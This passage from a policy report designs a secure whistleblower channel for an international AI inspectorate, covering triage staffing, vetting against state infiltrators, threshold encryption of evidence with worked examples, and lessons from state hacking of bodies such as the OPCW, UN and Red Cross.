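Before the unit shares anything, a reviewer tries to identify the source from the draft summary, using staff lists and publications. If fewer than 20 people could have known everything in it, the average suspicion per person would be above 5%, the limit suggested earlier for a source who could go to prison. The case officers would then have to cut more detail. In the engineer's case, the summary might say only that building 4 contains undeclared machines.

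| Role | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Two case officers | The original report and the mailbox | Other officers' cases |
| Technical analyst | The working version | The original and the mailbox |
| Reviewer | The draft summary and questions for the source | The original |
| Head of the unit | Final summaries and urgency ratings | The originals, unless a source is in danger |
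| System operators | Encrypted files and technical faults | Any readable report |
| Officials who plan inspections | The final summary | Everything else |

### How many people sort tips at the SEC

The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). Beri and Baker cite critics who consider its team of 30 to 50 employees far too small for this work.

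The SEC's whistleblower office has about 30 people, including contractors, who mainly assess claims for rewards and probably don't sort the tips. A separate Office of Market Intelligence does the sorting. In early 2021 it had three full-time staff for the early stage and 13 full-time and two part-time staff for the later stage, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips Complaints and Referrals Program* (2021).

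These people also handle complaints and referrals that do not come from whistleblowers. The SEC received 45,130 submissions of all kinds in 2024, according to Duane Morris' *SEC Division of Enforcement*. Figures from 2020 are the best guide to the staff's workload because they are closer to the date of the staff count. From mid-March to the end of September that year, the office sorted about 16,000 submissions, 71% more than in the same period of 2019, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Enforcement Division Releases Report; Fewer Actions in 2020 vs. 2019* (2020). That is about 115 per working day. If all of them passed through the three early-stage staff, each person had about 12 minutes per submission.

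A few people can account for much of the inflow. Two individuals sent the SEC nearly 7,000 tips in 2023 and more than 14,000 in 2024. They also sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips it received in 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The SEC's rewards suggest that reports about cases already under investigation are worth reading. Of the 47 people it rewarded in 2024, 27 prompted a new investigation or examination, and 20 contributed significantly to an investigation already open. The inspectorate's staff should not set a report aside just because inspectors already suspect the site.

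### An estimate for the inspectorate

An AI inspectorate would hear from a much smaller industry than the SEC does, but its reports would take longer to check. Suppose it received 2,000 reports a year, or about eight per working day, and one in 20 described a possible serious violation. The hours shown in the table for each report include the time of everyone who works on it.

| Type of report | Reports a year | Staff hours per report | Total hours |
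|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or too vague | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Plausible but needs checking | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Possible serious violation | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| All reports | 2,000 | | 10,600 |

If each person has 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave and training, the unit needs about seven people. It would need more to cover several languages, weekends, and cases from which some staff are excluded. Eight case officers, four technical analysts, two reviewers, two system operators and a head would make 17. The SEC had about as many people sorting tips in 2021, but it received about 14 times as many reports a day as this unit would.

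The staffing estimate depends mostly on the serious reports. If each took 120 hours, the basic requirement would rise from 7 people to 11. Doubling the number of irrelevant reports would add only about one person.

### Floods of machine-written reports

A state could use a language model to write 5,000 different reports a day. At the SEC's early-stage pace, the inspectorate would need about 130 people just to read them once. The state might even want the inspectorate to hire temporary readers in a hurry, because some of those readers could be the state's agents.

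The unit should read reports with proof of employment first, and then a random sample of the rest, say 100 a day. At that rate, staff would need 50 working days to read 5,000 reports that arrived in a single day. If 5,000 arrived every day, a genuine report without proof would have only a 2% chance of being read. An electrician at a secret site without proof of employment would probably do better to report through a lawyer.

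Giving priority to reports from lawyers also has dangers. At the SEC, lawyers who have won rewards before dominate the whistleblower programme, and about a quarter of the award money has gone to clients of former SEC lawyers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022). An inspectorate that favoured lawyers it knew could create a similar business for former staff who represent sources. It should accept reports from any lawyer whose professional registration it can check, and bar former triage staff from representing sources for several years.

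### The Russian officer who sought an ICC internship

In April 2022, the Netherlands refused entry to a man who was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. He had a Brazilian passport in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira, but the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine. The AIVD concluded that he could have gathered intelligence at the court, recruited sources and gained access to its computer systems, and might have influenced its cases.

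An FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov* describes how Cherkasov built his false identity. He first entered Brazil on a Russian passport in 2010 and obtained Brazilian documents in the false name that year. He later took a degree at a university in Washington, and from January 2020 he applied for jobs at the United Nations, the ICC, American companies and research institutes. That month, after a student trip to Israel, he allegedly sent his handler the names of people he had met. An intern in the triage unit could likewise send a handler the names of its staff.

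The evidence for his real identity is strong. According to the affidavit, the Russian consulate in São Paulo confirmed in May 2022 that he was a Russian citizen named Cherkasov. A Brazilian court sentenced him that July to 15 years in prison for fraud, not espionage. The United States charged him in March 2023 with acting as a foreign agent (US Department of Justice, 2023). The affidavit's account of his spying is an allegation made to support those charges.

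Cherkasov's cover had weaknesses that a thorough check could have found. The woman named as his mother on his birth certificate had died in 2010, and her death certificate listed no children. A close relative of hers had never heard of a son. But he had a passport issued by Brazil and a real American degree, so a recruiter who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The Dutch service stopped him after he had secured the internship.

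### Recruitment and vetting

International bodies depend on member states for money and often for staff. Governments may nominate candidates for posts or lend officials for a few years. They can also pressure their own nationals on the staff by threatening a relative or promising a good job at home.

Secondment is the quickest way to find people with rare skills, such as engineers who have run large training jobs. But seconded officials usually expect to return to the government that sent them, which may decide their next promotion. So the triage unit should not use seconded staff for casework, though they could train its analysts using invented reports. Nominations carry a similar risk if the inspectorate must choose from a state's list, because the state can fill it with loyal candidates.

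Open recruitment lets the inspectorate choose its own staff and offer them long careers, which makes them less dependent on a government. It would not have kept out Cherkasov, who applied for jobs like any other candidate. The inspectorate would also struggle to match AI industry salaries. Many of its analysts might therefore come from AI laboratories and hope to return. They could recognize a former colleague from her writing or her account of a project, so nobody should handle reports about a former employer.

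Excluding nationals of the inspected state from a case is simple and removes people whom that state can easily threaten. However, the rule would not exclude an officer who hid their nationality, and the unit would lose people who know the country's language and laboratories. Excluding someone can also reveal which country a report concerns. If the unit takes its only Chinese case officer off a new report, she can guess that it is about China. Permanent teams would avoid this because nobody would be reassigned when a report arrived. One team could have no American staff and handle every report about the United States, and another could do the same for China.

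Vetting by several states could catch what one service misses. In Cherkasov's case, Brazil held the family records, while the Dutch service knew about his link to the GRU. An inspectorate could ask the host country and at least two other states, chosen from rival blocs, to check each candidate. It should also interview relatives and former teachers itself. These checks might take months, and each service would learn who was joining the unit and what personal problems could make them vulnerable to pressure.

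No state should have a veto over appointments to the triage unit, because the United States and China could each use one to block capable candidates. A state that objects to a candidate should have to present evidence to the inspectorate, which would decide. The unit should also take no interns, since a placement of a few months doesn't justify the background checks required.

### Controls inside the unit

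Even good vetting will miss some people, and a government may recruit an honest official years later, so the unit needs to limit what each person can see. Suppose each of the 17 staff has a 2% chance of secretly working for a hostile state. If all of them can read every original report, there is a 29% chance that a hostile person can read the engineer's. If only her two case officers can read it, the chance falls to 4%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the difference shows the value of compartments, in which staff see only their own cases and do not know what others exist. If four pairs of case officers shared the work equally, a hostile one would still see about a quarter of the reports.

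Two-person access means that two officers must both log in before the system opens an original report. The inspectorate could strengthen this by dividing the decryption keys among institutions in different countries. The rule prevents an officer from copying files alone, but officers can still remember what they read together.

The system should also record each time someone opens a file or tries to. Auditors from outside the unit could check these logs every week for attempts by staff to open cases not assigned to them. They would need only staff names and case numbers, not the reports. A fixed weekly check avoids drawing attention to a particular case.

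| Control | Cost in speed | Cost in morale |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Two officers may investigate the same site without knowing it | Staff cannot discuss hard cases with most colleagues |
| Two-person access | A report waits if one officer is away and no substitute is ready | Experienced staff may feel that nobody trusts them |
| Outside checks of logs | Officers must explain unusual access | Staff may avoid a legitimate search for fear of questions |
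| Test files | Staff spend time on invented reports | Staff may feel that managers are trying to trap them |
| Complaints about the unit | An inquiry may hold up a case | An honest officer may face a malicious accusation |

### How a leak would show

A leak is easiest to trace when its wording matches a particular document. In 2014 Reuters published an article about ten investment companies that the SEC was investigating. The article mirrored an internal email that an enforcement official had sent to colleagues, including someone in the office that sorts tips. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2015) opened an inquiry that July and took almost a year to complete it, long enough that a state could find and arrest several sources.

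A state that receives a leaked report is unlikely to publish it, so the inspectorate would have to look for other signs of a leak, such as a laboratory erasing logs shortly before a visit or several sources falling silent. These can have innocent explanations, so staff should compare visits prompted by reports with routine ones. If inspectors found recent deletions on six of ten visits prompted by reports but on only one of ten routine visits, they should suspect a leak.

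Security staff could detect leaks sooner by giving each compartment an invented report that mentions a different fictitious supplier with its own website. If someone outside the unit looked up one of these suppliers, the leak probably came from the compartment that had read about it. The invented reports must never point to a real team, because the state might arrest an innocent person. A state that recognized the test could visit a website to frame an honest official, so a single visit should lead to further tests rather than a dismissal.

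### Reporting the unit itself

Staff also need a way to report their own managers. An official can harm a source by hiding their report or failing to register it, and the access logs might not show it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Findings Related to the Former SEC Ombudsman* (2022) describes anonymous allegations that the ombudsman had failed to enter tips as the rules required and had made false statements to auditors about the tip programme. Investigators found that the ombudsman had misrepresented facts in a written response about how the office handled tips.

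The SEC's inspector general could investigate because that office is not part of the units it examines. The inspectorate would also need an outside panel, with its own anonymous mailbox. The panel should not answer to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would sit, because a complaint might concern a leak to one of them. Staff should give the panel case numbers instead of copies of reports, and the panel should open an original report only if it cannot settle the complaint otherwise.

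The panel could also send test reports through the public channel and check whether staff register and assess them on time. It should compare the number of reports the server has received with the number staff have registered. Each year it could publish rounded figures for reports, staff and waiting times, so that potential sources could see whether the unit was keeping up. It should not publish monthly figures, because in a quiet month they could help a state work out when a report had arrived.

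## Encrypting evidence and dividing the keys between countries

Limiting which files each officer may open is of little use if one computer holds the key to every file. An intruder who copied that key could read the whole archive, which would hold 10,000 reports after five years at 2,000 a year. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, point out that a sole key holder also puts integrity and availability at risk. A fire could destroy the key and leave every report unreadable. Backups would prevent that, but each one is another copy of the key that could be stolen.

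The inspectorate could instead divide the key among institutions in different countries, called custodians, that each hold one share. No inspectorate has done this, so most of the practical evidence comes from electronic elections, which have used divided keys for years.

### Splitting a secret into five shares

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola and two do not. To let any three of five custodians recover a secret number, a dealer chooses a random parabola whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret, and gives each custodian a different point from elsewhere on the curve.

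Suppose the secret is 11, and the dealer picks 5 and 2 at random for the other coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x* + 2*x*²

All results are remainders after division by 17.

| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 5 + 2 = 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 + 10 + 8 = 29 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 + 15 + 18 = 44 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 + 20 + 32 = 63 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 + 25 + 50 = 86 | 1 |

Any three custodians can recover *f*(0) by multiplying each share by a fixed number and adding the results. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 3 × 1 − 3 × 12 + 10 = −23, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. For custodians 3, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, so the sum is 100 − 180 + 6 = −74, which also leaves a remainder of 11.

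Two custodians learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. Custodians 1 and 2, for example, would know only that the secret is 3 − 36 plus custodian 3's share. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret, so they could not work out which is right even with a quantum computer.

Shamir's method is vulnerable at two points, because the dealer knows the secret at the start and whoever uses it later must combine three shares on one computer. If a spy had infected that computer, opening a single report would expose the entire archive.

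### Decrypting without assembling the key

Threshold encryption removes both weak moments. The custodians create the key jointly, and each uses its share to do part of the decryption. The same five shares can show how this works, using powers of 8 and keeping only the remainders after division by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 powers, so the exponents follow the arithmetic of the first example.

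1. The archive's public key is 8¹¹ = 23.
2. To store a file, the triage unit's computer picks a random number, 3, and calculates 8³ = 100 and 23³ = 13. It encrypts the file with a key derived from 13, stores the 100 next to the file, and erases the 3 and the 13.
3. To open the file, officers send the 100 to custodians 1, 2 and 3. Each raises it to the power of its own share and returns the result, called a partial decryption: 100¹ = 100, 100¹² = 64 and 100¹⁰ = 30.
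4. The officers combine the answers with the same multipliers as before, now used as powers: 100³ × 30 ÷ 64³ = 13.

Nobody has calculated 11. The officers have learned only the 13, which opens this one file.

The encrypted files should stay at the inspectorate, so that three corrupt custodians would still have to steal a file to read it. Custodians should also encrypt their answers so that only the officers' isolated computer can decrypt them, because anyone with the file and three readable answers could open the file.

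A custodian could spoil the result by returning a false number, so each one publishes a check value at the start. Custodian 2's check value is 8¹² = 81. When custodian 2 later returns 64, it adds a zero-knowledge proof that the power that turns 8 into 81 also turns 100 into 64. If the proof fails, the officers know who sent the bad answer and can ask another custodian.

### Creating and renewing the shares

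Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, compare methods of creating joint keys for elections. In the simplest method, each key holder, called a trustee, picks a secret key and publishes the matching public key. The joint public key is the product of these public keys, and its secret key is the sum of the trustees' secret keys. The program takes about a dozen lines of Python, so an expert can check it on the spot. However, decryption requires every trustee.

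If three of the five custodians are to be enough to decrypt the evidence, each custodian must act as the dealer for its own secret. It draws a parabola, keeps one point and sends one to each of the other four. Each custodian then adds the point it kept to the four it received. The parabola in the example could be the sum of five such parabolas, each known only to the custodian that drew it.

The custodian that publishes last can cheat. It can create a key pair, divide that public key by the values the others have published, and announce the result as its own contribution. The joint public key is then the one it created, whose secret key it knows. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published protocol was open to this attack when most trustees were dishonest. A high threshold makes the attack easier. If decryption required four of five custodians, two dishonest ones could cheat because the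 three honest ones would hold too few points to notice. To prevent this, each custodian must prove that it knows the secret behind its contribution, using the kind of proof Schnorr devised.

Custodians should also meet in person to compare the keys they have received, since someone who controlled the connection between them could substitute others.

An intelligence service might steal one share this year and two more over the next five. Custodians can guard against this by refreshing their shares, which means adding the points of a new parabola whose value at zero is 0. If they jointly drew *x* + *x*², they would add 2, 6, 12, 3 and 13, and their new shares would be 3, 1, 5, 15 and 14. The first three new shares still give 3 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 5 = 11. A thief who combined the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 with the new share of custodian 3 would get 3 − 36 + 5 = −28, which leaves 6 instead of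 11. Refreshing works only if custodians erase their old shares, and it doesn't help if the thief already has three shares from the same period.

The same procedure can exclude a custodian by leaving it out of the refresh, and a related procedure can add a replacement. Neither procedure changes the public key.

### Standards and quantum computers

Threshold encryption has no official US standard yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Brandão and Peralta work, issued their call for designs in January 2026 and plans to use the results to guide future recommendations. By November, teams had submitted 60 previews in three rounds, according to NIST (2026). Most concern digital signatures, and NIST had not set a deadline for complete submissions.

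The delay matters because a state could copy an archive encrypted as in the example and read it once it had a quantum computer. Three of the previews, Amber, Adamas and THQC, offer threshold decryption designed to resist quantum computers. In an abstract on the news page of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo describe drawbacks in existing schemes based on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum encryption. In some, the partial decryptions grow quickly with the number of custodians, and others have been proven secure only against weaker attackers. An inspectorate with five custodians could probably tolerate the larger partial decryptions, but it should not accept a scheme proven secure only against weaker attackers.

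Until a tested scheme is ready, the inspectorate could protect each file with two keys, both needed to open it. Threshold encryption would protect the first. The unit's computer would split the second using Shamir's method and encrypt each custodian's share with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method that NIST has standardized. A quantum computer might recover the first key but should not be able to recover the second. The officers' computer would have to assemble the second key to use it, but that key works for only one file.

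### Choosing how many custodians must agree

Requiring more custodians to decrypt the archive makes it harder to break into, but also raises the risk that too few will be available to open it. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of being compromised by an attacker and a 5% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others. If decryption requires three of five custodians, the chance that an attacker compromises exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. The chance of compromising four or five adds another 0.05%, for a total of about 0.86%.

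| Custodians needed | Chance that an attacker controls enough of them | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 85.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.997% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 97.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 77.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 99.98% |

The 10% and 5% figures are illustrative, but the comparison holds for a wide range of values. Requiring every custodian to take part is dangerous even when custodians are reliable, and requiring a bare majority does well on both measures.

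In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, lost the results of its own election. It used Helios, an online voting system, and divided the decryption key among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt the results. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). The association voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December, with a new threshold that required only two of the three parts. It also promised clearer written instructions for trustees, and the trustee who had lost his part resigned.

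According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had required all three trustees to decrypt the votes because it considered collusion between two of them a much greater danger than locking itself out. Its new rule lets any two trustees decrypt the votes, which removes that protection. On the table's assumptions, the change raises the risk of a break-in from 0.1% to 2.8% and cuts the risk of a failed count from 14% to below 1%. This trade-off is sensible for an election that members can repeat, but an inspectorate can't count on a second chance, because the source may have fled or been arrested. It should therefore add custodians instead of accepting a two-of-three rule.

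Fear of such a failure can also lead organizers to undermine the division of the key. Benaloh and colleagues note that voters would blame the organizer for a lost key more than the volunteer who lost it, which gives the organizer a reason to keep copies. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees' devices and thumb drives with copies of the keys stayed in safes that the election administrator controlled. Anyone who could open those safes had a good chance of getting around the threshold. An inspectorate that kept spare shares at its headquarters would create the same weakness.

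### Why allied custodians count as one

The figures in the table hold only if custodians fail independently, and those in states with close ties may not. Suppose the five shares went to institutions in Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and Switzerland. The first three countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group led by the United States. If a single decision by the group had a 10% chance of exposing all three shares, the chance of a break-in would be 10%, the same as with a single key, instead of 0.9%. If only two of the five custodians were linked in this way, the chance would be 2.8%.

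The division of keys should guard against refusals to open a file as much as against break-ins. If opening a file takes three of five custodians, any three can also block it by refusing. No bloc should therefore hold more than two of the five shares. Two could go to states close to the United States, two to states close to China, and one to a state outside both camps.

The United States and China might each demand a veto over opening files, arguing that reports contain their laboratories' secrets. Either can already stop a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft. A veto over files would also let the accused government keep inspectorate staff from rereading the accusation, so the inspectorate should refuse the demand.

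With only five custodians, a small boycott could block access to a file. If two refused to help with a file about their ally, the officers would need all three of the others, and all three would be available only 86% of the time. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, the officers would need four of the remaining five, which would be possible 97.7% of the time. Seven custodians also reduce the risk from alliances. If there were two pairs of allies, and compromising one member of a pair also compromised the other, the chance of a break-in would be 1.5%, compared with 2.8% for five custodians. The difficulty is finding seven suitable institutions.

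Politically independent custodians can still share a technical weakness. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees typically run identical software, so its supplier could make it leak every share. Swiss Post, which runs internet voting for Swiss elections, reduces this risk by holding four keys on machines with four different operating systems, although all four appear to be under its own authority. An inspectorate should pay for at least two independently written programs and use hardware from several manufacturers. Special processors that isolate keys and log their use would help, but two of the best-known designs come from American companies, Intel and AMD, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such designs.

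### Who could hold a share

A central bank has vaults and perhaps night security staff, but its government may be able to pressure it. A university's cryptography department could do its own review of the software, though its building is probably easier to burgle. A humanitarian organization may have experience keeping names from governments, but it might fear losing access to a country whose secrets it helped to expose. A mixture would be safer than seven institutions of one type. No custodian should be in the country that hosts the inspectorate, and the treaty would have to deal with court orders to surrender a share.

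Custodians also need grounds for refusing decryption requests. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees often just press the buttons they are told to press, and that few would notice a request for an extra decryption. The inspectorate's custodians could not read the files, so they would have to base their decisions on the requests. Each request could carry the signatures of two case officers and a reason from a short list, such as "source in danger" or "new evidence on the same site". A custodian that received more than an agreed number of requests in a month should stop answering them until the outside panel that hears complaints about the unit confirmed that the requests were genuine.

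A government with an informant inside a custodian could watch for requests and learn when the inspectorate was working on a case. The unit should therefore send a fixed number of requests on a regular schedule, say 20 every Monday, using dummy requests to make up the number when there are too few real ones.

### Opening a file in a hurry

The triage unit should be able to open new reports without the custodians' approval. It expects about eight reports each working day, and custodians asked to approve every one would soon do so without thinking. Reports could arrive encrypted under a short-lived key that only the triage unit holds and that two officers must use together. The unit would move each original into the divided archive after the first assessment, within a week at most. Someone who stole the current key could then read about 40 reports instead of 10,000.

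Officers will sometimes need an archived file at night, for example when a source asks for help to leave her country. Suppose each custodian has a 70% chance of answering within two hours. At least three of five would answer in time in 84% of cases, and at least four of seven in 87%, but at least four of five in only 53%. If custodians paid duty officers and each reached 90%, at least three of five would answer in time in 99% of cases. The unit should occasionally send false alarms to test the duty officers and hide real emergencies.

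Keeping an emergency copy of the whole key in a safe would be faster, but it would again give attackers a single target. *The Guardian* keeps sealed copies of the master key for its messaging system in tamper-proof bags with recorded serial numbers, according to the *CoverDrop White Paper*. A torn bag can reveal a theft only after it has happened, and the white paper suggests that a news organization might split the key into threshold shares instead. The newspaper also replaces the key every year so that its staff stay in practice. An inspectorate should do the same with its joint keys, because a custodian that has not used its share for years may have lost track of it.

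### Separate files for identity and evidence

Most people who work on a case need to know what happened, but very few need to know who reported it. The unit should therefore make two files from each report, one containing the evidence and one identifying the reporter, and encrypt them under different joint keys.

| | Identity file | Evidence file |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The original message, any name or contact details, asylum plans, details removed from the working version | The working version, technical analysis, retyped extracts from documents |
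| Usual reason to open it | The source is in danger, or a question depends on her exact words | Inspectors need the claim or its technical basis |
| Custodians needed | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| When to delete it | As soon as the source no longer needs protection or proof | When the case and any dispute about it have ended |

Original documents belong in the identity file even if they contain only technical data, because the laboratory may have marked each employee's copy. The two files should have unrelated random numbers, and only the identity file should record both. Otherwise, someone who stole a list of evidence files could match them to mailboxes.

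### Showing that nobody has changed a file

If inspectors find a violation, the accused state may claim that the inspectorate forged the report that led to the visit. Staff can guard against this by hashing each file on arrival, but a plain hash could expose the source. If a laboratory had given 1,024 employees differently marked copies of a document and then obtained the inspectorate's list of hashes, it could hash every copy and see whose matched.

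The unit should therefore hash each file together with a long random number that it keeps in the file. The result is a commitment, which fixes the content without revealing it. Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* that states use commitments to track warheads under a treaty without disclosing sensitive details.

Commitments can also show when a file existed. Each week, the unit could combine its new commitments in a hash tree, adding dummies to bring the total to 64, and publish the root in newspapers in several countries. *The Guardian* can similarly print hashes of its messaging system's keys in the paper so that readers can check them. To prove a file's date, the unit would show an arbitrator the file, its random number and six neighbouring hashes. This proves that the file existed by the week of publication, but not that its contents are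 true. Because the tree covers a whole week, it does not reveal the hour or day on which the source wrote.

The file also needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held, opened or copied it. Each entry should include the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove an entry without breaking the sequence. The unit could send custodians the hash of the latest entry with every Monday batch, so that headquarters could not rewrite the record unnoticed. Auditors could also compare the unit's log with the custodians' records. If custodians had answered 14 genuine requests and the unit had logged 13, somebody had opened a file in secret. Entries should use staff numbers instead of names, since anyone who obtained a list of names could use it to choose people to recruit.

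This record begins when the file reaches the server, so it cannot show whether a source had already edited the document to hide her identity or a state had forged it. Logs that inspectors copy at the site can have a stronger record, because the inspectors and the laboratory can jointly hash them before the copy leaves the building.

### Deleting files that someone may have copied

If an intruder has already copied a file, erasing the original from the inspectorate's disks leaves the copy readable by anyone who later gains control of enough custodians. Destroying the keys prevents this, even if nobody knows that the copy exists.

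With a new joint key every year, staff could re-encrypt the old files they still need, then ask the custodians to destroy their shares of the old key and their old ML-KEM keys. Not every custodian has to be honest, because an evidence key cannot be rebuilt once three of its five custodians have erased their shares. For an identity key divided among seven, four must erase theirs.

Benaloh and colleagues describe hardware that signs a statement confirming that it has erased its share. They warn that an administrator could declare a device faulty to avoid having to produce that statement. The other devices should then refresh their shares without the missing device, which makes its share useless. Custodians must destroy backups too. After creating keys for a university election in Belgium, the organizers destroyed the CDs they had used to start the laptops. An inspectorate could invite observers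 to watch a similar procedure.

The random number in each commitment should be deleted along with its file. The published root would remain in the newspapers, but nobody could use it to test whether a particular document had ever been in the archive. A source who might need proof for an asylum claim should be able to ask staff to keep her identity file longer. Staff should warn her that four custodians can open the file as long as it exists.

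## Defending the inspectorate against state hackers and close-access teams

Dividing the keys protects archived reports, but case officers still read new ones on computers in a building that outsiders can park next to. States have attacked other international organizations through their networks, staff and buildings. Most of the public evidence of these attacks comes from the victims, who tend to disclose little, or from governments accusing a rival.

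### Hotel Wi-Fi and a hired car

In October 2018, the United States charged seven officers of Russia's GRU with hacking anti-doping bodies and other organizations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, they first worked from Russia, setting up web addresses that resembled those of the World Anti-Doping Agency and sending its staff spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick the recipient into revealing a password. If that failed, or the stolen accounts did not give enough access, a second team travelled to the target and attacked the Wi-Fi there.

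One team went to Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics. The indictment alleges that the hackers captured an Olympic official's passwords that August and used them to get into an account in WADA's database. They used the account several times between 25 August and 12 September, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016). WADA learned of the intrusion on 13 September, the day the hackers began publishing athletes' medical information. It suspected phishing at the time, but the later indictment points to Wi-Fi, so a victim's first explanation of a break-in may be wrong. WADA closed all the accounts created for the Games, turned off automatic password resets and began keeping more detailed logs.

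A few days later, two of the officers travelled to an anti-doping conference in Lausanne, Switzerland. They allegedly broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi and then into a senior Canadian official's laptop. Their colleagues used the official's passwords to enter a Canadian anti-doping body's network.

In April 2018, the same two officers and two others flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* says they hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW, with the boot facing the building. The boot held an antenna, hidden under a jacket and connected to equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi and capturing passwords. Dutch military intelligence had noticed the men two days earlier and worked out their plan, partly from another service's information. It stopped them while the equipment was running and escorted them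 out of the country that day. The ministry said this had prevented a breach.

The evidence in this case is unusually concrete. One officer had kept a taxi receipt for a ride from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow to the airport. Data from the seized equipment showed a connection to the Canadian official's hotel network in Switzerland. The American charges are accusations, but this evidence supports the part about Lausanne.

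OPCW (2018) reported increased cyber activity since the start of that year and said it had taken measures, but did not describe them. The intelligence service of the OPCW's host country stopped the car-park operation. The inspectorate would need similar help, but it could not rely on a host allied with the attacker. It should therefore also employ its own specialists to search for hostile devices.

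The four men had bought train tickets to Switzerland, where they planned to target a laboratory in Spiez that worked for the OPCW. A state might also target the outside experts who advise the inspectorate, so these experts should read case summaries in its building and take no copies home.

### Break-ins at the UN, the Red Cross and the ICC

Nobody has publicly identified the hackers in several other major cases. The fullest account is ICRC (2022), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross, which helps families separated by war to find each other, explained how the hackers got in and which of its defences failed. The main evidence on the UN's 2019 breach is an internal document described in Inquirer's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (2020). Turton and Mehrotra (2021) reported a second UN breach, and Steinbrecher's *UN data breach (2021)* records what changed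 afterwards. The International Criminal Court disclosed far less about its two incidents (ICC 2023; ICC 2025). ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026) covers the latest large case, at the World Food Programme.

| Victim | Way in | Time before discovery | What the hackers reached | What the victim changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | Flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software | From July to August | 42 servers, including three at the human rights office | Replaced passwords and rebuilt 20 machines |
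| UN, 2021 | Probably a staff password bought online | Unknown | Data useful for further attacks on UN agencies | Moved a system to a platform with multifactor login |
| Red Cross, 2021–22 | Unpatched flaw in login software | 70 days | Personal data of more than 515,000 people | Added two-factor login and better detection tools |
| ICC, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Tightened risk management and sped up security projects |
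| ICC, 2025 | Undisclosed | Short, according to the court | Undisclosed | Took unspecified steps to limit the effects |
| World Food Programme, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Names, locations, and ID and phone numbers from about 600,000 households | Undisclosed |

The evidence that states carried out these attacks is mostly indirect. The hackers who breached the Red Cross wrote code specifically for its servers and used tools that are not publicly available. The ICC's evidence in 2023 pointed to espionage. A UN official thought a state might have been responsible for the 2019 breach because the hackers were so skilled. A former American government hacker disagreed that they were so skilled, because they had cleared the UN's logs, whereas the best hackers edit them.

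The missing logs also make the UN's reassurances hard to check. Its human rights office said nothing confidential had been compromised. In the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, the spokesman said the server in Geneva had held only non-sensitive test data. But the leaked document listed dozens of servers and said staff were "still counting our casualties".

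Simple methods still work against well-defended targets. A state-aligned group recently got into 70 organizations through tailored emails and known flaws, and stayed in some for months, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers hit sensitive targets like finance ministries in over 37 nations*.

### Separating the channel from the office

The hackers who breached the UN obtained the accounts of domain administrators, who by default control every user account on their part of the network. If the triage unit shared the inspectorate's office network, a single stolen administrator password might give hackers access to the unit's computers too. The channel therefore needs its own servers, accounts and administrators, with no connection to the office network. Staff can carry summaries between the two on paper.

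This separation also protects the office. One researcher who read the UN document thought the hackers had entered through an online anti-corruption tracker. A reporting site is also a web application that strangers can reach, so hackers might try to get into the rest of the inspectorate through it.

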